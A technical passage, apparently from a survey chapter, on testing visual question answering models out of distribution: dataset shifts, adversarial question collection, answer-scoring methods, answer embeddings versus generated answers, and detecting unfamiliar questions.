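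Other errors seem to depend on how the question is phrased. In VQA v2, most questions with the answer "chair" ask what someone is sitting on, while in GQA they ask what kind of furniture something is. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 got 48% of the "chair" questions right on VQA v2 and 38% on GQA. GQA questions about animals usually contain the word "animal", whereas Visual Genome has questions like "Who is holding the Frisbee?". When ViLBERT trained on GQA was tested on Visual Genome, its accuracy fell 47 points on questions with the answer "dog" and 43 points on those with the answer "cat". The images also differ between the datasets, so these drops don't isolate the effect of phrasing.

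The models also had trouble with questions that combine several conditions, such as whether an image contains both bison and zebras. On GQA questions with the answer "no", ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 scored 24 points below the version trained on GQA. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to weak compositional reasoning, since VQA v2 has simpler yes/no questions. But an unfamiliar distribution of answers could produce the same gap, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also found that models trained on GQA failed on simple color questions in other datasets, and could not explain why.

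### Controlled splits and changes of dataset

Testing on a different dataset is closer to real use than testing on a controlled split such as VQA-CP, but the results are harder to interpret. A low score on VizWiz, for example, doesn't show whether blurred photographs, questions about printed text or unanswerable questions are responsible.

A tester can combine the two approaches by running one model on several datasets that each change something different. Huang and colleagues did this with PaliGemma-3B on ten datasets. The table shows the model's accuracy on seven of them before and after fine-tuning on VQA v2.

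| Dataset | What changes from VQA v2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | Nothing | 54.4% | 86.3% |
| IV-VQA | An irrelevant object is missing from the image | 64.0% | 94.4% |
| CV-VQA | A relevant object is missing, so the answer changes | 44.7% | 69.4% |
| VQA-Rephrasings | The question has different wording | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| OK-VQA | The question requires outside knowledge | 28.6% | 48.3% |
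| TextVQA | The question requires reading text in the image | 14.9% | 42.1% |
| VizWiz | Blind people took the pictures and asked the questions | 16.8% | 22.9% |

VQA-Rephrasings is a better test of phrasing than the "chair" example because it rewords each original question in three ways. PaliGemma scored about seven points lower on it than on VQA v2. So rewording questions affects even this newer model, but much less than switching to VizWiz does.

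PaliGemma's 63-point drop from VQA v2 to VizWiz again exaggerates the effect of training, because even ALBEF trained on VizWiz reached only 47.1% there. Huang and colleagues didn't train a version on VizWiz for comparison. Still, PaliGemma beat the ALBEF model trained on VQA v2 by 14 points on VQA v2 but by only three on VizWiz, where PaliGemma scored 22.9%. The two studies used different numbers of VizWiz questions, so the comparison is rough.

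In another of their experiments, PaliGemma scored 65.0% on VQA v2 after fine-tuning on a tenth of GQA's training data, and 86.3% on the same test after fine-tuning on VQA v2. This 21-point difference is almost the same as ALBEF's drop for the same pair of datasets, though fine-tuning on more GQA data might have narrowed it.

Huang and colleagues also measured how far each test set lies from the training data. For a test example with features z, the Mahalanobis distance is

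S(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a direction in which training examples vary little. With features that combine image and question, the average distance of a dataset had a correlation of −0.78 with PaliGemma's accuracy on it. Among the most distant examples, 46% paired an unusual question with an ordinary image, while only 10% paired an ordinary question with an unusual image.

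A tester can use such distances to find examples worth inspecting, but a small distance doesn't mean a test is easy. CV-VQA had the smallest distances, yet PaliGemma scored 17 points lower on it than on VQA v2.

A developer who tests only on VQA v2 might reject a fine-tuning method that improves accuracy on other datasets. For example, FTP, which limits how far the weights can move from their pretrained values, lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 86.3% to 81.8% but raised the average for OK-VQA, TextVQA and VizWiz from 37.8% to 42.0%.

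### Questions written to fool a model

Instead of taking questions from another dataset, a tester can ask people to find questions that a model gets wrong. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, built the AdVQA dataset this way, in three stages:

1. A crowd worker saw a COCO photograph and typed questions to MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge. The worker continued until the model gave a wrong answer or ten attempts had failed.
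2. Two other workers checked that the answer was wrong and that the question was valid, meaning that the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third settled disagreements.
3. Ten more workers answered each remaining question.

Workers asked 75,669 questions, and 28,522 of them (38%) passed the checks. It took about five attempts, or four minutes, to find each one.

| Predictor | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
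|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| Most frequent answer per kind of question | – | 27.4% |
| BERT (sees only the question) | 39.5% | 26.9% |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers tried to fool | 73.6% | 10.3% |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 71.4% | 26.6% |
| VisualBERT | 70.4% | 28.7% |
| UNITER (large) | 73.6% | 26.9% |
| M4C (can read text in images) | 67.7% | 33.5% |

The mix of questions explains some of the drop in scores from VQA v2 to AdVQA. Number questions, which are hard for these models, make up 42% of the AdVQA test set but 12% of VQA v2. Text in the image matters too. M4C, which can read that text, has the highest score on AdVQA although it is among the weaker models on VQA v2. Bad questions can't explain the low scores, because humans agree with each other more on AdVQA than on VQA v2. The answer list isn't the main cause either, because an ordinary VQA v2 list covers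 77.2% of the AdVQA questions.

Most of the models that use the image do no better overall than BERT, but that doesn't mean they ignore the image. VisualBERT scores 17.7% on "other" questions, compared with 9.3% for BERT. Its lower score on yes/no questions, 55.5% compared with BERT's 67.6%, cancels this advantage. The workers kept only questions that an image-based model had answered wrongly, and similar models probably make many of the same mistakes, while BERT makes different ones.

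This selection also makes the targeted model's score nearly meaningless, since it must be close to zero. Another copy of MoViE+MCAN with a different random seed scored 16 points higher. For the targeted model, the share of all the workers' attempted questions that fool it is more informative. The AdVQA score is useful for other models, but it becomes less specific to their weaknesses as models change.

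In Huang and colleagues' test, PaliGemma scored 49.8% on AdVQA after fine-tuning on VQA v2 alone. That is 16 points above M4C and about 41 below humans. PaliGemma has only 3 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### Correct answers that score zero

All of these scores depend on matching strings, and a model trained on another dataset is more likely to word its answers differently from the recorded ones. On Visual Genome, a model gets no credit for "table" if the recorded answer is "on table", or for "sunny" if the recorded answer is "clear". A model trained on Visual Genome would have learned that dataset's wording.

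To find out how much this matters, Agrawal and colleagues asked people to judge answers from the classification and generative versions of ViLBERT, trained on VQA v2, GQA or Visual Genome. They sampled 10,000 questions from each of those three datasets and used 1,440 answerable questions from VizWiz. Five people voted on whether each answer was correct for its image and question, and an answer counted as correct if at least four accepted it.

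Accuracy was up to 33.5 points higher when people judged the answers than under string matching. The increase was greater for the generative version on every test set, and on most test sets it was greater for models trained on a different dataset. The classifier usually scored higher under string matching, but the generative version scored higher on all four test sets under human judgment. The two versions came from different code, which weakens this comparison slightly. But on GQA, the classifier that people judged had scored 66.8%, five points more than the classifier built with the same code as the generative version, so a poor classifier doesn't explain the reversal on that dataset.

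Out-of-distribution accuracy remained lower than in-distribution accuracy, with a smaller gap. String matching had therefore exaggerated the failure without creating it.

In a few cases, accuracy was lower under human judgment, for example when the model trained on VQA v2 was also tested on it. Agrawal and colleagues cite errors in the recorded answers as an explanation. For each model and test set, they found between 48 and 128 answers that had earned at least 90% credit but that at least four people rejected. Out of 10,000 questions, these would lower accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The four-vote rule may lower it more, because it counts an answer as wrong whenever the vote is three to two either way, as it was on 32% of the questions. Giving those answers partial credit would be closer to how VQA accuracy treats disagreement.

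Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, did use partial credit in a later human study. Out of 22,100 answers, 16.3% received full credit from people but less than half from string matching. The opposite error, more than half credit for an answer that people rejected, occurred for only 1.7%. They sorted 400 of the wrongly penalized answers by cause, with some in more than one category:

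| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 34% | "balance" or "pushing" for what ski poles are for |
| More or less detail than expected | 28% | "on the right" for "right" |
| Synonyms | 21% | "plains" for "grassland" |
| Vague question or answer | 18% | "many" for a number of sheep |
| Same word in another form | 6% | "rectangular" for "rectangle" |

A list of synonyms would solve only part of this problem, because scoring also has to account for correct answers with different meanings. For example, annotators might write that ski poles are for balance, while the model answers that they are for pushing.

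### Scoring by containment or with a language model

A simple alternative is containment, which accepts a model's answer if it contains the recorded answer. Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024) compared containment with exact matching in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*. LLaVA, an early vision-language model that writes full sentences, scored 0% on VQA v2 under exact matching and 55.7% under containment. They had prompted LLaVA to explain its answers in detail, so the 0% score is partly due to the prompt.

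In a similar case, Huang and colleagues report that a LLaVA model scored 3.3% on VQA v2 before fine-tuning and 72.5% after fine-tuning on a tenth of the data. Much of that gain probably came from learning to give short answers.

Forcing a model to answer briefly can also lower its accuracy. Ging and colleagues asked BLIP-2, another generative model, to name objects, and settings that favor short answers lowered one version's accuracy from 57.1% to 35.3%.

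LAVE, a scoring method by Mañas and colleagues, uses a language model to judge answers. The language model receives instructions, eight worked examples, the question, the human answers and the answer being scored, but not the image. It writes a short reason and then a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which is converted to a score of (r − 1)/2. Rare human answers are often mistakes, so LAVE leaves out any human answer given less than a quarter as often as the most common one.

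The question "Where is the dog?" from the VQA v1 example shows how the three methods differ. Two annotators wrote "on floor" and one wrote "floor". Exact matching and containment both use the rule min(1, 0.3 × n) here. The last column gives the score that a good judge should assign.

| Model's answer | Exact matching | Containment | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on the floor" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
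| "The dog is on the floor" | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| "The dog is not on the floor" | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Containment rightly accepts the second answer but also accepts the third, which it should reject. It also accepts an answer that lists several possibilities if one of them is right.

Ging and colleagues compared automatic scoring methods with human scores on VQA v2. GPT-4 with ten worked examples had a correlation of 0.97 with the human scores, containment 0.91 and exact matching 0.53. For BLIP-2's short answers alone, exact matching reached 0.84. So exact matching is tolerable for models that answer in a word or two, and containment is a reasonable choice when a judge model would cost too much.

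Mañas and colleagues found lower agreement across a wider range of models and datasets. GPT-3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human scores, compared with 0.60 for VQA accuracy. The two studies used different answers and different kinds of correlation, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.69 doesn't show how much better GPT-4 is as a judge. LAVE helped most where the dataset had only one recorded answer. For BLIP-2's answers on Visual Genome, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

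On yes/no questions, however, exact matching agreed with people slightly better than the GPT-3.5 judge did (0.91 vs. 0.88). Many of these questions have both "yes" and "no" among the human answers, which seems to make the judge less reliable. A tester can therefore use exact matching for yes/no questions and a judge for the rest.

The judge also accepts some answers that merely repeat the question. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" as the answer to a question about what a device generally does. Such errors inflate the scores of weak models most, because those models give more wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge can also reject a valid answer that annotators missed, because it can't check the image. Mañas and colleagues needed the image to judge 12 of 100 answers themselves, but giving the judge a caption of the image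 hardly improved its agreement with people.

These judges date from 2022 and 2023, and current language models may well make fewer mistakes. A tester should still have people score a few hundred answers and compare their scores with the judge's, separately for in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions. If the judge is more lenient on one type of question, its leniency will change the measured drop, even if its overall agreement with people is high.

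### Asking a follow-up question

Even a perfect judge has to decide how to score an answer that is true but too general. If the recorded answer is "Newfoundland dog" and the model outputs "a black dog standing in the water", the model may have failed either to identify the breed or to interpret the question as being about the breed.

Ging and colleagues deal with this by asking again. They turned ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 object classes, into a VQA test by cropping each image to the object and asking questions such as "What's this?". The scoring then works as follows:

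1. A separate network turns the answer and all 1,000 class names into vectors. The answer is correct if the right class name is the most similar one, so "a mountain lion" counts as "cougar".
2. If the answer is wrong, the program looks up the broader categories that contain the correct class, such as "dog", and picks the one most similar to the answer.
3. If the similarity is high enough, the program asks "What type of dog is this?". Otherwise it asks "What type of object is this?", to avoid giving away the category.
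4. The program scores the second answer in the same way.

| Model | First answer | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT version) | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA | 45.1% | 57.1% |
| InstructBLIP (T5 version) | 41.1% | 55.4% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on VQA v2 | 24.5% | 34.7% |
| X2-VLM (large), fine-tuned on VQA v2 | 23.7% | 33.5% |

All five models improved by about 10 to 14 points, so some of the first answers had failed only because they were too general. The two models fine-tuned on VQA v2 still scored far lower than the others. When asked what type of shoe a picture showed, X2-VLM answered "black" instead of "slip-on shoe". It may have learned to answer with colors from VQA v2, which has many color questions, but the two fine-tuned models also differ from BLIP-2 in size and design.

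The procedure is somewhat generous because it uses the correct answer to decide when a model gets a second attempt and sometimes to choose a helpful category. A model that guesses between two breeds would gain from the second attempt alone. A tester could estimate this advantage by giving the same models a second attempt with only the general question, "What type of object is this?", and comparing the gains.

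## Replacing the answer list with answer embeddings or generated text

A classifier can't give an answer that isn't on its list. Some developers remove this limit by computing a vector for each answer from its words, which lets a model score answers it never saw in training. Others let the model generate its answer as text. Either change lets the model give more answers, but it may still never choose the new ones. In ZST-VQA, the dataset with held-out words, adding the missing answers to the list left accuracy on them at 0.00%.

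| Output format | Answers the model can give |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Those on the list it was trained with |
| Answer embeddings | Any answer that someone adds to the candidates |
| Generative model that ranks candidates | Any answer that someone adds to the candidates |
| Generative model that writes freely | Any sequence of tokens |

### Scoring answers by their vectors

Hu and colleagues train two networks together. One turns the image i and question q into a vector f(i, q), and the other turns an answer a into a vector g(a) of the same length, 1,024 numbers. The score of an answer is the inner product of the two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

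p(a | i, q) = exp(f(i, q) · g(a)) / Σ exp(f(i, q) · g(a′))

The sum runs over all candidate answers a′. Suppose f(i, q) is (2, 1) for a picture of a woman running, and the answer vectors are (1, 0.5) for "running", (0.9, 0.6) for "jogging" and (−1, 0.5) for "pizza". The scores are 2.5, 2.4 and −1.5, and the probabilities are 52%, 47% and 1%. The answer network starts from word vectors learned from large amounts of text, in which "running" and "jogging" are already similar, so the model can give "jogging" a sensible score even if no training question had that answer.

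The sum is a problem in training because Visual Genome has more than 201,000 different answers. Hu and colleagues use negative sampling, which replaces the full set at each training step with the correct answers to all questions in the current batch and 3,000 others drawn at random. Without the random answers, the model would be trained against only the few answers in its batch and would learn less about the rest. With SAN as the image-question network, they raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 56.7% to 60.0%, and accuracy on "other" questions from 45.7% to 51.3%. The benefit leveled off at about 2,000 random answers.

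Answer embeddings are almost as fast as a classifier, since the answer vectors can be computed once and stored. With 1,000 candidates, a batch of 128 questions took 22.1 milliseconds, compared with 22.0 for a classifier. A version that processed the image, question and answer together took 368 milliseconds.

Hu and colleagues then tested models on datasets that weren't used to train them. One was qaVG, a multiple-choice version of Visual Genome with six wrong options per question.

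| Tested on | Trained on | Classifier | Answer embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| qaVG | qaVG | 53.0% | 62.6% |
| qaVG | Visual7W | 42.8% | 54.8% |
| qaVG | VQA v2 | 37.6% | 54.8% |
| Visual7W | Visual7W | 53.7% | 65.6% |
| Visual7W | VQA v2 | 45.8% | 60.2% |
| VQA v2 | VQA v2 | 59.4% | 60.0% |
| VQA v2 | Visual7W | 19.1% | 19.8% |
| VQA v2 | qaVG | 25.6% | 25.8% |

The 12-point gain from Visual7W to qaVG is limited evidence of better transfer, because embeddings also gain 9.6 points when both models train on qaVG itself. On qaVG, the classifier loses 10.2 points when trained on Visual7W instead of qaVG, and the embedding model loses 7.8. The evidence for better transfer is stronger when the models train on VQA v2, where the classifier loses 15.4 points and the embedding model loses 7.8.

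Answer embeddings help very little when the test is VQA v2. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its many yes/no questions, because the words "yes" and "no" have little meaning for an embedding to capture. But without those questions, the gain was still only 1.4 points after training on Visual7W and 0.4 after training on qaVG. The test format probably matters too. Visual7W and qaVG are multiple-choice tests, so the model has to pick an unfamiliar correct answer over only three or six others, and a classifier cannot score an option missing from its list. On VQA v2, the model has to choose among the 3,000 most frequent answers.

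### Predicting a point in answer space

Shevchenko and colleagues keep the classifier and add a second output, a vector p that should lie close to the vector of the correct answer. If dᵢ is the distance from p to the vector of answer i, the loss for that answer is

dᵢ if answer i is correct, and max(0, δ − dᵢ) if it is wrong

The second part pushes p away from a wrong answer only when the two are closer than the margin δ. The final choice weights the classifier's scores and the distances equally.

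On GQA, this raised accuracy from 53.46% to 54.40%, averaged over five training runs. A control that assigned the pretrained word vectors to the wrong answers reached 53.78%, so about a third of the small gain didn't depend on matching the vectors to the right answers. On ordinary VQA v2, the method made no difference.

To test unseen answers, Shevchenko and colleagues divided VQA v2 so that training and test shared no answers. They replaced the stored answer vectors with those of the 1,187 test answers and turned off the classifier. Their model scored 27%, compared with about 15% for Hu and colleagues' method. Random guessing would score about 0.1%, so the model transferred some of what it had learned to the new answers. Some of its wrong answers were close in meaning to the correct ones, such as "floorboard" for "floor" and "ochre" for "gold".

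However, the candidate answers in this test were all new. In ZST-VQA, the candidates also included familiar answers, and the new ones were never chosen. A tester should run both versions, the first to see whether a model can tell new answers apart and the second to see whether it would ever choose one over a familiar answer in practice.

### Reporting rare and unseen answers separately

Research on questions about videos has the same problem with fixed lists. *Learning to Answer Visual Questions from Web Videos* (2022) reports that the correct answer was outside the training vocabulary for 3% of test questions in one video dataset, 6% in another, and 16% and 19% in two more. In *Open-vocabulary Video Question Answering* (2023), Ko, Lee and colleagues divide answers by how often they occur in training: more than 100 times (base), 11 to 100 times (common), 1 to 10 times (rare) or never (unseen).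 They took four existing models and replaced the classifier with a comparison between the model's output and answer vectors. These are the results on MSVD-QA, a dataset of short video clips, before and after the change:

| Model | Base | Common | Rare | Unseen | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-one | 62.6% → 62.8% | 31.5% → 34.0% | 4.5% → 6.3% | 0.0% → 0.4% | 42.8% → 43.8% |
| JustAsk | 65.9% → 65.6% | 37.8% → 37.9% | 13.6% → 13.6% | 0.0% → 6.3% | 47.5% → 47.7% |
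| VIOLET | 77.5% → 70.6% | 10.5% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 6.7% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 43.6% → 49.5% |
| FrozenBiLM | 72.7% → 72.2% | 48.3% → 48.2% | 18.9% → 21.6% | 0.0% → 16.1% | 54.9% → 55.8% |

The overall scores of the original All-in-one and VIOLET differ by less than a point, but VIOLET correctly answered only a third as many questions with common answers.

All four models could in principle choose an unseen answer after the change, but two of them almost never chose one correctly. The other two, JustAsk and FrozenBiLM, contain pretrained language models. FrozenBiLM gained the most, 16.1 points. It treats the answer as a hidden word to fill in, which is what its language model was pretrained to do. The modified version also blends each answer vector with those of similar words, but this accounts for only 2.4 points of the gain. Being able to score a new answer therefore seems to help only if the model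 already has some information about the word.

The 16.1% is also optimistic for real use, because Ko and colleagues included the unseen test answers among the candidates. A developer who doesn't know which new answers users will need can't do that. But the scoring is also sometimes too strict. FrozenBiLM answered "chinchilla" for a video of a chinchilla and got no credit, because the recorded answer was "animal".

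### Writing the answer as text

A generative model needs no candidates. It gives an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on the probability

P(answer) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

where every factor also depends on the image and the question. Suppose a model has never seen "blue jay" as an answer but knows the phrase from captions. It might start with "blue" with a probability of 0.2 and continue with "jay" with a probability of 0.5, which gives "blue jay" a probability of 0.1. If "bird" has a probability of 0.6, the model will answer "bird". It can write the new answer, but the familiar one is likelier, just as with a classifier.

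In *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation* (2021), Cho, Lei and colleagues compared choosing from a fixed answer list with generating the answer as text, using the same networks, VL-T5 and VL-BART, for both. These are pretrained language models that also receive features of 36 image regions. The classifiers chose from the usual 3,129 answers for VQA v2. Of the 26,280 test questions, 1,558 had a best answer that wasn't on this list.

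| Model | Output | Best answer on the list | Best answer off the list | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-T5 | Classifier | 70.2% | 7.1% | 66.4% |
| VL-T5 | Generated text | 71.4% | 13.1% | 67.9% |
| VL-BART | Classifier | 69.4% | 7.0% | 65.7% |
| VL-BART | Generated text | 72.1% | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| UNITER | Classifier | 74.4% | 10.0% | 70.5% |

The classifiers score above zero on the off-list questions because a less common human answer that is on the list can still earn partial credit.

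Generating answers freely nearly doubles VL-T5's score on these questions, but only to 13.1%, which is still very low. The highest possible score may be well below 100%, because when the best answer isn't on the list, often only a few annotators gave it. String matching also gives no credit for correct answers that are worded differently. And the answers are rare in training, so any model trained on likelihood is less likely to give them. To find out how much each of these matters, a tester would compute the highest possible score on the 1,558 questions with every human answer allowed, and have people judge a sample of the generated answers. The tester would also check that the fine-tuning data included off-list answers, since the generator had no chance to learn them if a developer removed them to match the classifier's list.

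Only a small part of the generator's overall advantage comes from questions whose best answer is not on the classifier's list. These questions make up 6% of the test, so a six-point gain on them adds about 0.4 points to the overall score. VL-T5 gained 1.5 points overall, and the other 1.1 came from questions whose best answer the classifier could have given.

Pretraining may explain this. Before fine-tuning, VL-T5 and VL-BART had already been trained to generate answers to questions from VQA v2, GQA and Visual7W, while the classifier's output layers were new. The outputs that Cho and colleagues compared therefore differed in whether they had been pretrained, as well as in whether they generated text or chose from a list.

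### Is the list, the training data or the pretraining responsible?

ALBEF allows a more direct test of the list. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) pretrained it in *Align before Fuse* to match images with captions and to fill in hidden words in captions. For VQA, they added a text decoder, which ranked a list of candidate answers by how likely it was to generate each one instead of writing freely. A model described as generative may therefore still be choosing from a list, and a tester has to check the code to find out. The open-source library MMPretrain has both modes for the related model BLIP, called "rank" and "generate".

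Agrawal and colleagues tested ALBEF both by having it rank a list of answers and by having it generate text. Their main results, including those in the previous section, come from generated text. The version pretrained on 14 million images scored 72.37% on VQA v2 with ranking and 72.09% with generation. Across all 16 combinations of training and test dataset, the two methods differed by at most 1.4 points, and neither was consistently better. After training on VQA v2, the model scored 19.81% on VizWiz with either method.

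The same trained weights produced both sets of answers, so only the restriction to the answer list changed. Removing it after training made almost no difference, even on out-of-distribution datasets. The model presumably wrote few correct answers that weren't on the list.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained ALBEF as a true classifier and tested both formats on VQA-CP, with and without pretraining on captioned images:

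| Output | Pretraining images | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | None | 64.0% | 40.1% | 23.9 |
| Generated text | None | 61.4% | 36.6% | 24.8 |
| Classifier | 4 million | 70.0% | 44.4% | 25.6 |
| Generated text | 4 million | 71.0% | 49.2% | 21.8 |
| Classifier | 14 million | 70.3% | 45.2% | 25.1 |
| Generated text | 14 million | 72.1% | 49.6% | 22.5 |

The generator scores 3.5 points lower than the classifier on VQA-CP without pretraining, but 4.8 points higher with pretraining on 4 million images. Pretraining adds 12.6 points to the generator's VQA-CP score and only 4.3 to the classifier's. If the answer list caused the failure on VQA-CP, the generator should do better in every pair of rows.

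The likely reason is again the output layers. ALBEF's decoder starts with pretrained weights, whereas the classifier ends in two new layers trained only on the VQA training data. Agrawal and colleagues' results for ViLBERT fit this explanation. They found that training its generative version was more stable when only the encoder was pretrained, and that pretraining generally helped this version about as much as it helped the classifier. A direct test would train ALBEF's generator with a pretrained encoder and a randomly initialized decoder. If its advantage on VQA-CP disappeared, the pretrained decoder would be responsible.

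The drop is still more than 21 points in every row. The answer list covers nearly all VQA-CP answers, and pretraining on 14 million images reduced the drop no more than pretraining on 4 million did. The most plausible cause of the shared part of the drop is that all six versions learned from the same skewed training answers. The differences between their drops are harder to interpret, because each drop compares two copies of a model trained on different data, and the generator also has more layers than the classifier.

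### When a fixed list is still reasonable

These results suggest that replacing the list is worthwhile mainly when the test or the intended use requires answers that the list lacks. A list does little harm when the valid answers are known in advance and rarely change. GQA, with its small set of answers, is close to this. Another case could be a program that reports land use from satellite photographs, if the only acceptable answers are the categories in a map legend. A list would then guarantee a valid category, and exact matching would be enough to score the output.

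Researchers who study answer priors also still use classifiers. Zhao and Jiang's 2026 study of bias builds on UpDn, which makes its results comparable with those of earlier methods.

Before deciding to keep a list, a developer should collect a few hundred questions from the intended users, have people answer them without seeing the list, and compute the ceiling, which is the highest accuracy the list allows. If the ceiling is as low as that of the VQA v2 list on blind people's questions, it rules out using a list. If the set of answers will grow, answer embeddings are more practical than a classifier, because adding an answer requires only a new vector. The developer then has to check that the model chooses the new answers when they are correct.

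A generative model can also rank a list of valid answers. Like a classifier, it then always gives an answer from the list, but it keeps its pretrained output layers. In Agrawal and colleagues' test, ranking barely reduced accuracy.

### Detecting questions that a model shouldn't answer

A classifier always outputs something from its list, even if no entry is correct. One safeguard is to compute a score for each question and withhold the answer when the score is too low. The simplest score is answer confidence, the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer.

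Shi and Lee (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering*, tested whether such scores can separate VQA v2 questions from unfamiliar ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random VQA v2 example gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares the confidence of X-VLM, a pretrained model fine-tuned on VQA v2, with two alternatives:

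- **Question likelihood** comes from a separate model that learned to write VQA v2 questions for images. The score is the probability it gives to the actual question, P(q | i)^(1/n), where n is the number of words. The exponent keeps long questions from scoring low just because of their length.
- **Attention** is the largest weight that X-VLM gives to a single word or image region, averaged over its attention layers.

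| Unfamiliar examples | Answer confidence | Question likelihood | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (template questions) | 0.583 | 0.884 | 0.880 |
| VizWiz | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.953 |
| CLEVR (rendered shapes) | 0.670 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Cartoon scenes | 0.656 | 0.755 | 0.562 |
| Familiar images, unfamiliar questions | 0.605 | 0.956 | 0.998 |
| Unfamiliar images, familiar questions | 0.549 | 0.792 | 0.630 |
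| Questions about objects not in the image | 0.726 | 0.620 | 0.652 |
| Average | 0.644 | 0.817 | 0.811 |

Answer confidence is a poor signal on most of these tests, and using a more accurate model hardly improves it. UpDn averaged 0.629, although it scored 11 points lower than X-VLM on VQA v2 itself. Confidence is a poor signal partly because it depends on how many answers are plausible. X-VLM was very confident on "Does the keyboard sit beside the mug?", which has only two plausible answers. A strong answer prior also raises confidence. For example, a model that has learned that 80% of plates are white can be confident about the color of a plate it has barely recognized.

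Confidence beat both other scores only on ordinary questions about objects missing from the picture. A developer could therefore combine it with one of the others, but would need to test the combination.

A model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly. X-VLM answered 55.8% of GQA questions correctly without training on GQA, so a detector that recognized and refused all of them would discard more correct answers than wrong ones. A model can also get an ordinary-looking question wrong, such as one about the color of a black plate. Shi and Lee point out that no individual example in VQA-CP is out-of-distribution in their sense, so a detector of this kind can't be expected to catch errors caused by the answer prior.

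For a model with a fixed list, a more relevant test measures how well the score separates questions the list can answer from those it can't. The tester uses human answers to group questions by whether any entry on the list would earn credit, then computes the AUROC between the two groups. The tester then sets the threshold on separate questions and reports both the share of questions refused and the accuracy on the rest, since a model can reach high accuracy by answering only the easiest questions.

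## Testing vision-language models whose training data are unknown

A test is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular set of training data. Testers who use VQA-CP know that set because they train a new model on it. A current vision-language model comes already trained, often on data that its developer describes only partly, so an outside tester can't tell which questions are out-of-distribution for that model.

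The older test sets are especially doubtful because models may have trained on them. VQA-CP consists entirely of VQA v2 questions whose answers have been public for years, and GQA is public too. A model with unknown training data could score high because it memorized the answers, trained on the more balanced answers in VQA v2, or used the image well.

### Checking for old test questions

A tester should start with the developer's documentation. If it lists VQA v2 as training data, VQA-CP can't serve as an out-of-distribution test. VQA-CE and GQA-OOD may still work if the developer left the validation and test questions out of training. If the documentation doesn't mention these datasets, that is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on their questions, since websites and other datasets may contain copies.

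*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* describes how researchers now look for leaked test items after training, for example by searching the training data for word sequences that also occur in the test. This requires access to the training data. It also works poorly for VQA, because a question like "What color is the plate?" could appear in the training data even if the test item didn't leak. To identify a leak, the tester would have to find the same question with the same image.

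The tests below change or remove the image and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. They don't require knowledge of the training data.

### Priors from a dataset and priors from the world

The classification models in earlier sections learned their priors from VQA training sets, for example that the answer to "how many" is often "2". A vision-language model may have learned such priors too, but it has also learned facts about the world, such as that dogs have four legs, and many of these come from text.

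Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, studied how much a model learns about the visual world before it receives any images. They trained language models on text alone, connected them to an image encoder, and then trained the combined models on images with text. The final models answered questions about images better as the first stage included more text involving reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, until this text made up about 75% of the data. Text describing objects, colors and spatial relations also mattered, but a small amount was enough. The ability to recognize things seemed to come from varied web text rather than from any one subject.

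Han and colleagues treat this knowledge as a useful ability, and their main experiments measure how much it helps. It becomes a problem when a model follows it instead of what a clear image shows.

A photograph of a dog with five legs can help separate priors learned from a VQA dataset from general knowledge about the world. If the question is "How many legs does this dog have?", the answer "2" suggests a prior from the dataset, "4" suggests knowledge about dogs, and "5" suggests that the model counted the legs. A single answer is weak evidence because the model may have miscounted, but a pattern across many such images would be informative.

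Some older findings carry over to current models. As in the plate example, a model will still answer "4" if the visual evidence is too weak to outweigh what it learned in training. Blind baselines are also still necessary. Findings specific to the answers in VQA v2, such as which number a model defaults to or how far its accuracy falls on VQA-CP, don't carry over.

### Removing the image

The simplest test is to ask every question twice, with and without the image. On a multiple-choice test, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

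surviving share = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

If a model scores 70% with the images and 40% without them on questions with four options, it keeps (40 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 33%, of its above-chance accuracy without the images. Like any blind baseline, this measures how predictable the answers are without the images, but it doesn't show whether the model ignored the images when it had them.

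Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, report that models could answer over 15% of the items in existing tests of language priors without an image, although the designers had chosen answers that contradict common sense. They found three reasons:

- **Lucky guesses.** Qwen3-VL-2B was right about the date of the spring equinox, but it had given all four options similar probabilities.
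- **Badly worded questions.** "What is unusual about the color of the rose?" hints that the answer isn't red.
- **Unusual priors.** Qwen2.5-VL-3B expected dolphins to be pink.

Models also differ in the answers they give without the image. Ma and colleagues compared these answers across six models and found that agreement was below 80%. A tester who chooses one prior answer in advance for all models will therefore misjudge some of them.

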